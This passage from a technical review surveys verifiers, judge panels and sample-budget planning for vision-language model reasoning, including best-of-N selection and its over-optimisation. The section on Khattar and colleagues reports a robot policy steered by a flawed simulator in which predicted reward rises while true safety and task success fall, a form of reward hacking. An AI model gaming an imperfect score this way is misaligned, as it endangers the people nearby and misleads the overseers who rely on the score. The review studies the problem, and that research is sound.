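These gains probably came from the extractor's list of facts, which the judges also received when EVPV was attached. The gate can't have caused them, because a step counts as correct if its reward is above zero, and multiplying a reward by a positive number doesn't change its sign. Qwen3-VL-235B, which wrote the extractor's training examples, gained the most. The list may have helped it use details it could already detect.

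Changing the threshold of a sign-preserving gate should also leave the F1 unchanged, but the published F1 varies between 66.7 and 67.5 across thresholds. The scoring procedure may therefore have differed from its description.

When Wang, Guan and colleagues randomly changed a growing share of the listed facts, F1 fell steadily for every judge they tested, which confirms that the facts matter. EVPV-PRM scored 62.1 with an empty list and 59.8 with a shuffled one, so wrong facts did more harm than missing ones. With the list but no image it scored only 54.9, so the facts can't replace the image. Dropping facts from the list gave 35.8, far below the score with no facts at all, so something else probably went wrong in that test.

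### Best-of-8 results

Better step verdicts did not improve selection on every benchmark. The table gives accuracy for InternVL2.5-8B with one answer and with the best of eight.

| Benchmark | One answer | VisualPRM | EVPV-PRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| MathVista | 64.5% | 68.5% | 76.3% |
| MMMU | 56.2% | 60.2% | 67.8% |
| LogicVista | 36.4% | 43.8% | 45.3% |
| WeMath | 23.5% | 36.5% | 37.5% |
| MathVision | 17.0% | 25.7% | 22.1% |
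| MathVerse-VO | 22.8% | 35.8% | 29.5% |

On an unweighted average of the six benchmarks, EVPV-PRM leads VisualPRM by 1.3 points. With the 26-billion-parameter generator, it leads by 1.0 point but again loses on MathVision and MathVerse-VO. With the 38-billion-parameter generator, it leads by 4.2 points and wins on all six benchmarks.

Wang, Guan and colleagues attribute the gains to better handling of visual premises, citing larger improvements on visually demanding benchmarks. The result on MathVerse-VO doesn't fit that explanation well, because this benchmark puts the entire problem in the image.

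The candidate pools may also have differed. The VisualPRM figures may come from its own study, while EVPV prompts the generator to take a different route in each candidate and to state its visual premises. Either instruction could change which answers enter the pool. The comparison also lacks a majority vote, which would have produced most of VisualPRM's original gain with this generator.

An alternative scoring rule gives a rough idea of how much the gate contributes. It ranks candidates by the share of their steps with a positive reward, so the gate can't affect the ranking. On the five benchmarks with published results for both rules, the alternative kept about 92% of the 8-billion-parameter generator's improvement over a single answer. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from the verifier and the facts it reads.

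### Errors in the checklist and the facts

EVPV relies on the generator to report which steps depend on the image, so its gate doesn't catch a false premise that the generator doesn't declare. In an audit of 1,780 steps, InternVL2.5-8B left out 10.6% of image dependencies and the 38-billion-parameter version left out 1.2%.

The extractor makes mistakes too. Human annotators checked its output on 534 questions and found that the image supported 82% of the listed facts, but only 74% of the relations. The lists contained 92% of the facts needed for a solution.

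Even a few missing facts can distort the ranking. The lists included 90% of the necessary measurements. If omissions were independent, a candidate that correctly stated five measurements would have a 40% chance of including at least one that was missing from the list. That claim would get a support score of 0, which would bring the gate close to 0 for every visual step in the candidate. With two other claims supported at 0.9, *r* would be 0.009, and a reward of 0.8 would fall to 0.006.

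A candidate that never states the missing fact would avoid this penalty. EVPV can therefore favour candidates that state fewer visual claims, much as some caption rankings favour captions that name fewer objects. Reusing one list for every candidate saves computation, but one extraction error can then affect the whole pool.

### Spending a budget on the most useful checks

EVPV checks every claim a candidate declares, including those that don't affect which candidate is chosen. *Best-of-Evidence* (Zhang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) instead reserves its limited budget for checks that could change the choice.

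The method first merges equivalent claims from different candidates and records which candidates include or contradict each one. In the mugs example, candidates 1 and 3 include the claim that there are five red mugs, and candidates 2, 4 and 5 contradict it, so checking the image once affects all five scores. If every candidate included the claim that the mugs are on a shelf, checking it would not help rank the candidates.

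In principle, checking claims that candidates share can take far fewer checks than checking whole candidates. Suppose 64 candidates contain every combination of answers to six yes-or-no questions, and exactly one candidate is right. Six perfect checks, one per question, identify it. Checking whole candidates would take 60 checks to exceed a 95% chance of finding it, because the chance after *q* checks and a final guess is only (*q* + 1)/64.

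The advantage depends on accurate checks. With 16 candidates and four questions, a system whose checks are each right 90% of the time picks the right candidate 66% of the time (0.9⁴). If each check is right only 60% of the time, that falls to 13%, about twice the rate of guessing. Real candidate pools also rarely contain every combination of claims.

Best-of-Evidence starts with scores that reflect how often each answer appears, so with no budget it returns the majority answer. If a check supports or contradicts a candidate, the method updates that candidate's score *s* to *s′*:

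$$\log\frac{s'}{1-s'} = \log\frac{s}{1-s} \pm \log\frac{\kappa}{1-\kappa}$$

The sign is positive for support and negative for contradiction. The index *κ* measures how well that type of check separates correct candidates from wrong ones:

$$\kappa = 0.5 + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[P(\text{correct} \mid \text{supported}) - P(\text{correct} \mid \text{contradicted})\big]$$

At *κ* = 0.5, the check has no effect. The table shows the mugs example if a check confirms that there are five red mugs. Each candidate's starting score is the share of the pool that gives the same final answer.

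| Candidate | Final answer | Starting score | After a check with *κ* = 0.70 | After a check with *κ* = 0.52 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 (correct) | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 2 (correct) | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.62 |
| 4 and 5 | 3 | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.58 |

Even the stronger check selects candidate 3, which counts the mugs correctly but then subtracts wrongly. Confirming a visual premise can't expose a later reasoning error. Candidate 2 reaches the right answer but scores lower because it miscounts the mugs. That penalty is desirable if the aim is a truthful description, but not if only the final answer matters.

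Before each check, the method estimates how much the check would raise the top score on average and divides that by the effort assigned to the check. Looking up a claim in structured data counts as 1 unit of effort, asking a VLM about one claim counts as 4, and asking it to judge a complete answer counts as 8. Zhang and colleagues chose these values and didn't measure time or money.

### Why most local checks helped so little

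The main tests gave each question a budget of 16 units. Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B produced 16 candidates per question for four sets of medical image questions, and the much larger Qwen3-VL-235B-A22B checked them. The last column of the table shows how much more often supported candidates were correct than contradicted ones.

| Type of check | Range of *κ* | Difference in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One claim, whole image | 0.502 to 0.539 | 0.4 to 7.8 points |
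| One claim, focused view | 0.505 to 0.534 | 1.0 to 6.8 points |
| Structured look-up | 0.275 to 0.624 | −45.0 to 24.8 points |
| Whole answer | 0.608 to 0.715 | 21.6 to 43.0 points |

An index near 0.5 means that the result gave little information about which candidate was correct, not that the VLM was guessing about the claim. On the three sets with open-ended answers, the checks covered the scan type, body region, view, main finding and one other attribute. An answer can easily have the right scan type and body region but the wrong diagnosis.

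On PathVQA, a set of pathology questions, candidates that two of the structured look-ups supported were less likely to be correct than candidates they contradicted. The claim categories came from radiology and often didn't suit pathology images. The update rule reverses the effect of such checks, but it needs labelled answers to identify them. Zhang and colleagues estimated *κ* from the same questions they used for testing, which favours their method.

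A weak check can rarely overturn a vote. At *κ* = 0.52, reversing a lead of 0.60 to 0.40 takes six checks, even if each one supports the trailing candidate and contradicts the leader, but a budget of 16 units allows only four. A single whole-answer judgement at the highest measured index, 0.715, would reverse the same lead and use 8 units. The shared local claims, the method's main innovation, were therefore usually less useful than judgements of complete answers.

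### Small gains over voting

Best-of-Evidence improved on voting by 0.26 to 0.58 points:

| Test set | Coverage | Majority voting | Gain over voting | 95% interval for the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQA-Med | 82.1% | 63.3% | 0.26 points | −0.47 to 0.99 |
| PathVQA | 61.5% | 29.3% | 0.43 points | 0.05 to 0.81 |
| PMC-VQA | 65.1% | 36.4% | 0.58 points | 0.19 to 0.97 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 64.7% | 33.4% | 0.40 points | −0.15 to 0.95 |

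The intervals for the gains on VQA-Med and MedXpertQA-MM include zero. Even taken at face value, the gains close only 1% to 2% of the gap between voting and coverage. On PMC-VQA, where the gain was largest, the method corrected 240 errors from voting and introduced 182 new ones.

Even these gains may not come from the rule for choosing checks. On VQA-Med, Best-of-Evidence beat randomly chosen checks by 1.11 points, but the random method couldn't use whole-answer judgements. When both methods could check only individual claims on MedXpertQA-MM, the difference was 0.15 points, or three questions out of 2,000.

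On MedXpertQA-MM, voting failed on 1,333 of the 2,000 questions. In 706 of those cases, slightly more than half, no selector could have helped because none of the 16 candidates was correct. The other 627 candidate pools contained a correct answer, although some may be lucky guesses, since the questions are multiple-choice. Best-of-Evidence corrected 20 of those 627 errors and replaced 12 of voting's 667 correct answers with wrong ones.

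### Using disagreement between judges

*VERDICT* (Sinha, Tilaganji and colleagues, 2026) checks each step as the generator writes it. The generator proposes three versions of the next step, and three judges score each version from 0 to 1. A visual judge assesses whether the image supports the step, a logical judge whether it follows from earlier steps, and a contextual judge whether it stays relevant to the question.

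A plain average would treat scores of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.9 the same as three scores of 0.7. VERDICT treats the disagreement as a warning. It moves each judge's original score *ŝ_i* towards the average of the other judges' adjusted scores:

$$s_i = \frac{\text{average of the other adjusted scores} + \lambda_i\hat{s}_i}{1+\lambda_i}$$

A larger *λ_i*, which is 1.5 for the visual judge, 1.0 for the logical judge and 0.8 for the contextual judge, keeps a judge's adjusted score closer to its original one. Solving the three equations together turns scores of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.9 into 0.80, 0.54 and 0.77. VERDICT accepts a step if the adjusted scores average more than 0.6 and their mean distance from that average is below 0.1. These scores average 0.71, but their mean distance is 0.11, so VERDICT rejects the step, though it would accept three scores of 0.7.

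The accepted version with the highest average becomes the next step. If VERDICT rejects all three, it subtracts each version's mean distance from its average and takes the version with the highest result. The adjustment preserves an average weighted by *λ*, although Sinha and colleagues state that it leaves the average unchanged. This weighting also gives the visual judge more influence on the ranking.

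Across six benchmarks, VERDICT raised the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 66.3% to 70.2%. Choosing steps by the judges' plain average score raised it to 68.7%, so the way VERDICT handles disagreement between judges added about 1.5 points, and the judges' scores accounted for the rest. The system took 3.8 times as long to run as the generator alone.

Disagreement is only a moderate warning sign. On two benchmarks, the spread of the adjusted scores separated steps in wrong solutions from steps in correct ones with AUROCs of 0.65 and 0.66. On one of them, 3DSRBench, VERDICT was more accurate when it ranked every version without rejecting any (60.3%) than when it used rejection (59.0%). Rejecting contested steps can evidently remove good ones on questions about spatial relations.

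VERDICT's three judges are copies of Qwen2.5-VL-7B with different prompts, and the generator in the main tests is the same model. The judges also improved the results of three other generators on 3DSRBench by 2.5 to 4.0 points, so the gains don't depend on using one model for both roles. But if the judges misread the image in the same way, they can agree on a false premise, and that agreement will make VERDICT more likely to accept the premise.

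## How many candidates to draw, and when more do harm

Under the accept/reject formula, drawing more candidates never lowers the chance of answering a single question correctly. Under best-of-N it can, because a larger pool is more likely to contain a rare wrong answer that the verifier scores very highly. A fall in true quality caused by stronger selection on an imperfect score is called over-optimisation.

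### When the highest scores are wrong

Iyengar derives an exact formula for selection by highest score. It sorts scores into bins from lowest to highest. For bin *b*, *r[b]* is the probability that a candidate falls in the bin, *r_c[b]* is the probability that it falls there and is correct, and *R_b* is the probability that it falls in that bin or a lower one. If the selector breaks ties at random, its success rate with N candidates is

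$$P_N = \sum_b \left(R_b^N - R_{b-1}^N\right)\frac{r_c[b]}{r[b]}.$$

The expression in brackets is the probability that the highest-scoring candidate lies in bin *b*. The fraction is the bin's precision, the share of its candidates that are correct. As N grows, almost every pool contains a candidate from the top bin, so the success rate approaches that bin's precision, regardless of the verifier's precision in the other bins.

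In this invented example, half of all candidates are correct, but most of those in the small top bin are wrong:

| Score bin | Correct candidates | Wrong candidates | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| Middle | 0.39 | 0.11 | 0.78 |
| Bottom | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.22 |

With four candidates, the highest score falls in the top bin with probability 1 − 0.95⁴ = 0.19, in the middle bin with probability 0.95⁴ − 0.45⁴ = 0.77, and in the bottom bin otherwise. Weighting each bin's precision by these probabilities gives a success rate of 0.65. The next table compares choosing the highest-scoring candidate with accepting every candidate in the top two bins and choosing one of them at random.

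| N | Coverage | Highest score | Random accepted candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 0.94 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| 16 | 1.00 | 0.46 | 0.73 |
| 64 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 0.73 |

Best-of-N success peaks at four candidates. With 64, 96% of pools contain at least one candidate from the verifier's top-scoring bin, but four-fifths of the candidates in that bin are wrong. The verifier has this fault despite an AUROC of 0.72, so an overall score well above chance does not rule it out. If correct candidates in the top bin instead made up 4% of all candidates and wrong ones 1%, success would rise towards 0.80 as more candidates were drawn.

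Selecting the highest-scoring candidate can also work well. Iyengar found that it beat the best fixed acceptance threshold by 4.4 points with 16 attempts on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs. But the same type of score can be much less reliable on one benchmark than on another. Selecting answers with a score that combines many weak verifiers gave correct answers to 86–93% of MATH-500 problems, compared with about 81% for language-model judges. On GPQA, it gave correct answers to about 43%, below the 46–49% from a single judge call.

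*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports that text-only studies commonly find that performance rises and then falls as the number of candidates, N, increases. It also notes that combining several reward models reduces the problem without eliminating it. There is less evidence from visual reasoning. In the VisualPRM experiments, the outcome reward model did slightly worse with 128 candidates than with 64, but the drop was small enough to be noise.

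### Robot actions chosen by a flawed simulator

The most direct test with visual input used a vision-language-action model, which is a VLM that outputs robot movements. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied the model π0.5 on 60 simulated tasks with safety constraints, such as moving objects without touching a person's hand.

At each decision, the model proposed between 1 and 75 short sequences of movements. The verifier, a physics simulator, predicted the next five control steps of each sequence and scored it with equal weight on safety and task progress. The robot then carried out the highest-scoring sequence.

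Khattar and colleagues put errors only in the verifier. They either added noise with a standard deviation of 10 cm to the predicted object positions or made the simulated arm respond too weakly or too strongly to commands. They then rescored the chosen actions with the accurate simulator, which also served as the perfect verifier. In the table, "safe completion" means finishing the task without breaking a constraint.

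| Verifier | Tasks | N | Safe completion | Episodes with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | All 60 | 1 → 75 | 43.8% → 49.8% | 10.3% → 4.5% |
| Flawed, three errors pooled | All 60 | 1 → 75 | 43.8% → 47.0% | 10.3% → 9.1% |
| Arm too strong | Human safety, level 2 | 30 → 75 | 82% → 70% | 10% → 18% |
| Arm too strong | Obstacle avoidance, level 0 | 30 → 50 | 34% → 14% | 4% → 16% |
| Position noise | Handing over a soda can | 5 → 75 | 50% → 10% | 0% → 0% |
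| Arm too weak | Placing a banana | 5 → 50 | 60% → 20% | 40% → 80% |

Averaged over all tasks, more candidates still helped slightly with a flawed verifier, though much less than with a perfect one. Khattar and colleagues chose the last four rows after seeing the results, so these rows show that more candidates can do harm, but not how often. The two groups have 50 episodes at each N, and the single tasks have only ten. With 18 repetitions per case, the drop on the human-safety tasks persisted (from 77% to 64%), but the drop on obstacle avoidance was weaker.

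A frying-pan placement task shows most clearly how the score can rise without quality improving. With position noise, going from 5 to 75 candidates raised the predicted reward of the chosen actions from 0.119 to 0.196, while their accurate reward fell from 0.004 to −0.001. The robot almost never completed the task safely, although it always did with a perfect verifier and enough candidates. The two group results are less clear cases of over-optimisation, because predicted reward also fell between 30 and 75 candidates.

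Filtering out actions that the simulator predicts to be unsafe doesn't solve the problem. Khattar and colleagues applied such a filter to saved decisions with position noise, and it still let through 95 unsafe actions with 5 candidates and 161 with 75. Some of that increase may come from acting more often. With 5 candidates, the filter left no action to choose at 268 decisions, while with 75 it always left at least one.

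A softer rule sometimes helped. It chooses candidate *i*, with score *s_i*, with probability

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{\beta s_i/\sigma}}{\sum_j e^{\beta s_j/\sigma}},$$

where *σ* is the typical spread of scores within a pool. At *β* = 0 the choice is random, and a very large *β* gives ordinary best-of-N. The table shows one of the better settings for each error, with 75 candidates.

| Verifier error | Best-of-N: safe completion / violations | Softer rule: safe completion / violations | *β* |
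|---|---|---|---|
| Arm too weak | 48.7% / 7.8% | 53.0% / 5.2% | 16 |
| Arm too strong | 47.8% / 9.5% | 52.2% / 7.2% | 8 |
| Position noise | 44.5% / 9.8% | 45.8% / 8.2% | 2 |

These settings were chosen by trying four values on the same tasks, so the gains are probably somewhat overstated. Two of the results also exceed the 49.8% that best-of-N reached with a perfect verifier, so the softer rule must do more than protect against simulation errors. The score covers only the next five control steps, so it is an imperfect guide to whether a task will be completed, even when the simulation is exact.

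Refitting the weights on safety and progress was less reliable. With position noise, the refit gave safety zero weight, and violations rose from 8.5% to 9.2%.

### When another judge adds little

Adding judges is an obvious remedy for a verifier that accepts wrong answers, but judges often share mistakes. If the errors of *n* judges have an average correlation of *ρ*, the panel carries about as much information as

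$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent judges. However many judges join, this number can't exceed 1/*ρ* while the correlation stays the same.

Two text-only studies measured this. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) used judges that chose the better of two responses. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) mainly used judges that decided how one sentence relates to another.

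| Panel | Average error correlation | Effective number of judges |
|---|---|---|
| Five open models with two prompts each | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Nine judges from seven model families | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 |

The majority vote of Kohli's nine judges was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best judge alone. On a second dataset, the panel scored 77.7% and the best judge 84.2%. When all nine judges agreed on the first dataset, they were still wrong 9% of the time. More sophisticated ways of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved.

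The effective number doesn't predict a panel's accuracy, because it ignores how good the judges are. Hossain and colleagues found that the three commercial models scored 93.3% by majority vote on one benchmark, while a mixed panel of 11 commercial and open models scored 91.5% despite having a much higher effective number, 3.8. On another benchmark, the mixed panel scored 71.3% and the commercial models 68.0%.

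Asking the same judges more often can even lower the precision ceiling. Let *T_k* and *F_k* be the rates at which a majority of *k* calls accepts correct and wrong candidates. Iyengar proves that *k* calls give a lower ceiling than one call exactly when

$$\frac{F_k}{F_1} > \frac{T_k}{T_1},$$

that is, when the extra calls inflate false acceptances by a larger factor than true ones.

In one of Iyengar's examples, 60% of wrong candidates pass a judge on three-quarters of calls, and the rest pass on 5%. One call accepts 47% of wrong candidates, but a majority vote over many calls accepts 60%, because it accepts every candidate that passes most calls. If the judge always accepts 90% of correct candidates and always rejects the rest, the majority vote accepts more wrong candidates but no more correct ones, so the ceiling for a question with *p* = 0.4 falls from 0.56 to 0.50. But if each call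 accepts any correct candidate with probability 0.6, a majority vote over many calls accepts nearly all of them, and the ceiling rises from 0.46 to 0.53.

Nine calls lowered the ceiling on 61% of MATH-500 problems and left the average almost unchanged. On GPQA, they raised the ceiling on 86% of questions, and the average rose from 0.57 to 0.64.

VLMs can share visual errors too. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) presents six questions on which three separately trained VLMs confidently gave the same wrong answer while ignoring the visual evidence. The questions were chosen because of this shared failure, so they don't show how common it is.

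Correcting for errors that models share can introduce new errors. Bugaud held a vote within each model family and then a vote between families. On VQAv2, this recovered 26 percentage points on questions where the majority had outvoted a correct best model. But it lost 1.5 points on a set of easier questions about 19 times as large, which cancelled the gain. A classifier trained on labelled questions did better. It took account of how many models and families supported each answer, and gained 0.6 to 2.5 points over a weighted vote on three benchmarks.

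### Labelling a small pilot

No fixed number of candidates or judges suits every system, so the choice needs a pilot with known answers. A workable procedure has five steps:

1. Collect questions typical of the intended use. Draw 16 to 32 candidates for each from the generator that the system will use, at the same settings.
2. Label every candidate as correct or wrong, and calculate coverage at several values of N.
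3. Calculate the accuracy of a single answer and of a vote on the same pools.
4. Run the verifier on every candidate. Measure its true and false acceptance rates within each question, and the precision of its highest scores.
5. Compare the possible changes at equal cost, then test the chosen one on questions that played no part in the choice.

The pilot doesn't need a new set of samples for each N. If a question has *n* labelled candidates and *c* of them are correct, the chance that a random subset of N contains a correct one is

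$$1-\binom{n-c}{N}\bigg/\binom{n}{N}.$$

If two of 16 candidates are correct, a random subset of four has a 45% chance of containing at least one of them. Averaging this chance over all questions gives the coverage for four candidates. Applying a vote or best-of-N to random subsets and averaging the results gives the accuracy of that method.

Verifier errors need measuring within each question because a selector only compares candidates for the same question. Suppose half the questions have *p* = 0.7 and half have *p* = 0.1, and a verifier gives every candidate 0.9 on the easier questions and 0.2 on the harder ones. Its AUROC over the whole pilot is 0.81, but it can't rank the candidates for any single question better than chance. Real verifiers show a milder version of this. On SWE-bench Verified, Iyengar found an AUROC of 0.79 for all attempts together and 0.75 within tasks.

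The measurements then point to different changes:

| Pilot result | Change to try |
|---|---|
| Coverage and selected accuracy both still rise with N | More samples |
| Coverage has levelled off at a low value | Another model that solves some of the blocked questions |
| Coverage is far above selected accuracy | Better checking |
| Best-of-N falls as N grows | Fewer candidates, a softer rule or an acceptance threshold |
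| Too many returned answers are wrong with every selector | Abstention on doubtful questions |

The gain from a second model is easy to overestimate. Iyengar calculated that adding Gemma-7B to Llama-3-8B-Instruct would gain 5 points on MATH if the two models' failures were independent, but the actual gain was 1.6 points.

A small pilot can detect only large differences. With 200 questions, a measured accuracy of 60% has a margin of error of about 7 points either way. That is precise enough to distinguish 90% coverage from 60% voting accuracy, but not to confirm the one-point gains that many selectors offer. The top scores need extra attention because they are rare. In the three-bin example, only about 80 of 1,600 labelled candidates would come from the top bin.

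### How a planned budget compares with fixed rules

SPLIT, the planner in Iyengar's study, automates much of this procedure. It fits the success formulas to data from a pilot, usually with 32 samples per task, and accounts for unequal difficulty, failures that models share and mistakes that judges repeat. It then predicts the success of each combination of models, sample counts, judge calls and thresholds that is within budget, and picks the best.

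Iyengar calibrated SPLIT on half the tasks in each benchmark and tested it on the other half. The fixed rules included always using the strongest model, spreading samples evenly over all models, and always asking nine judges. The table shows how many percentage points each approach fell short of the best choice in hindsight.

| Test | SPLIT | Best fixed rule | Worst fixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
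| MATH, simulated verifier | 0.54 | 11.95 | 19.81 |
| CodeContests, simulated verifier | 0.82 | 0.78 | 5.31 |
| CodeContests, real program tests | 0.62 | 0.94 | 3.74 |
| MATH-500, language-model judges | 0.06 | 0.05 | 1.69 |
| GPQA, language-model judges | 0.02 | 1.20 | 3.84 |
| SWE-bench Verified, scored repairs | 0.33 | 2.62 | 3.58 |

SPLIT's advantage is consistency. One fixed rule, a published formula for dividing the budget between candidates and checks, scored slightly higher than SPLIT on two benchmarks, but 1.2 points lower on GPQA and about 12 points lower on MATH. The MATH figure exaggerates the difference because the two best fixed rules there required a large model even when the budget was too small for one sample, and in those cases they returned nothing. On CodeContests with real tests, SPLIT's lead over the strongest model was not statistically significant.

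The software repair results show why the number of candidates and the strictness of checking need to be chosen together. With one attempt, requiring a verifier score of at least 0.5 cut the success rate from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the verifier rejected correct repairs and there were no other candidates to use instead. SPLIT used no verifier with one attempt, a lenient threshold with two, and a stricter one with four or more.

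A system can also draw fewer candidates by stopping once the verifier accepts one. If the system would otherwise choose at random among accepted candidates, further samples can't make its answer more likely to be correct. In simulations based on the CodeContests data, stopping early used 5–25% less of the budget with about the same success rate. Using the saved budget on unsolved tasks raised the success rate by about half a percentage point.

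SPLIT is much weaker at forecasting selection by highest score. On SWE-bench Verified, its predictions were off by 3.3 points on average, compared with 1.6 for a simple curve fitted to the pilot. The 0.33 in the table comes from a version of SPLIT that lets the verifier's error rates vary between tasks, while a version with one pooled set of rates lost 2.36 points. SPLIT also assumes that candidates for the same task are independent, so near-duplicates can distort its predictions.

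### Searching until a reliable check passes

A pilot sets the same number of candidates for every question in advance, but some questions need far more than others. Dughmi, Haghifam and Kalayci (2026), in *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify*, propose ADAP, an algorithm that adjusts the effort on each question as it goes. It assumes a score for ranking candidates that takes few resources to compute, and a more resource-intensive check that settles whether an answer is correct.

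If generating and scoring a candidate costs *c_g* and checking one costs *c_v*, then checking only candidates above a threshold has an expected cost of

$$\frac{c_g + c_v\,q}{s}$$

per solved question, where *q* is the share of candidates above the threshold and *s* is the share that are both above it and correct. Suppose generation costs 1, a check costs 10 and 15% of candidates are correct. Checking everything costs 11/0.15, or about 73. If a fifth of candidates score above the threshold and half of those are correct, checking only those costs 3/0.1 = 30.

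The best threshold isn't known in advance, so ADAP works in rounds, with a budget that roughly doubles each time. Each round adds candidates to the pool, ranks all the unchecked ones and checks those at the top, until one passes. Dughmi and colleagues prove that ADAP's expected cost is at most 154 times that of the best possible method that is given how scores relate to correctness on that question.

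That worst-case bound is loose. ADAP solved all 27 competition mathematics problems with about three times the smallest budget that would have sufficed in hindsight, and all 83 programming problems with about four times. The most economical fixed policy that also solved every problem needed 2.9 times ADAP's budget in mathematics and 5.5 times in programming. With the same average budget as ADAP, the best fixed policy succeeded on 74.4% of mathematics trials and 88.0% of programming trials.

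The guarantee rests on three strong assumptions. First, a higher score must never mean a lower chance of passing the check. This is false for the three-bin verifier, whose precision falls from 0.78 to 0.20 in the top bin. Second, the check must define correctness, so ADAP does not protect against wrong answers that pass it. Third, the generator must be able to produce a candidate that passes, because ADAP stops only when one does. The mathematics test left out 33 of its 60 problems because none of their 512 samples was correct. Dughmi and colleagues also prove that, without some assumption linking scores to correctness, no method can guarantee a cost within a fixed multiple of the best possible.

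### What a visual pilot has to add

SPLIT and ADAP have been tested only on text and code, where a program test or a known answer can often show whether an output is correct. A correct answer to a visual question can rest on a false premise about the image, so a visual pilot needs to label the answer and the premise separately. For captions, it needs to record both the objects mentioned that aren't in the image and the objects in the image that the caption omits. On multiple-choice questions, it should compare coverage with the rate expected from guessing.

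Human labels are also the best protection against judges that misread images. *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) shows examples in which three VLM judges gave high scores to fluent answers with miscounted objects, wrong colours or invented details. People miss some hallucinations too, so it is worth having a second annotator label at least part of the pilot.

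Candidates should come from the generator the system will use. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* with 16 candidates per prompt from Qwen3-VL-2B and 8B. Their verifiers were small linear scorers that read a VLM's internal activations, trained to prefer a real caption to a copy with a changed detail.

On captions, a perfect selector would have reached a CHAIR-S of 6–9%, so over 90% of the pools contained a caption that mentioned no absent objects. The scorers did no better than the generator's single most likely caption. Li and colleagues then retrained one of the scorers on 3,462 pairs of right and wrong outputs from the generators themselves, and CHAIR-S fell by 5.1 points. The retrained scorer reached only 61.5% on VL-RewardBench, a standard test of visual judges, while two earlier scorers reached 66.9% and 68.2%. A high rank on such a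 test is a poor reason to skip the pilot. The caption labels and the final measure both came from CHAIR, so the gain may be limited to the objects CHAIR covers.

The best selector also depended on the questions. Voting beat the scorers by 1.4 to 3.8 points on MathVista and MMMU. On a set of harder questions, where the larger generator's majority answer was wrong 32% of the time, two scorers beat voting by 7.2 and 10.8 points.

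A visual pilot should also include a single direct answer, because longer reasoning does not help with some questions. Sammani and colleagues suggest training a simple classifier to identify the questions that need more computation. *AVIS* (2026) learns how many samples to draw for each question, averaging only 2.12 on the general visual benchmark MMBench and 3.79 on the video benchmark Video-TT.

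Blank and altered images can show whether a verifier's score depends on the right visual evidence. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Look Again Before You Abstain*, scored a claim by how much the model's probability for it fell when a blank image replaced the real one. This worked for claims about objects, but it barely separated true from false claims about left and right, with an AUROC of 0.57. Comparing the real image with its mirror image instead raised the AUROC to 0.77, because flipping the image makes a true claim about left and right false.

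In a test of abstention with LLaVA-1.5-7B and an equal mix of true and false claims about objects, Xu and colleagues had to withhold over 80% of the claims to keep the error rate among the rest below 5%. They tried to recover some of the withheld claims by scoring each claim on five crops as well as the full image and keeping the highest score. As with best-of-N, taking the maximum also raised the scores of false claims. With a threshold set on the original scores, the error rate then exceeded the permitted level on almost every test split.

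Setting the threshold on the final scores, including any changes from crops, restored the limit on the error rate. With that rate guaranteed to stay below 10%, the system could assert 23% of claims without crops, 19% when it used crops for every claim, and 32% when it used them only for borderline claims.
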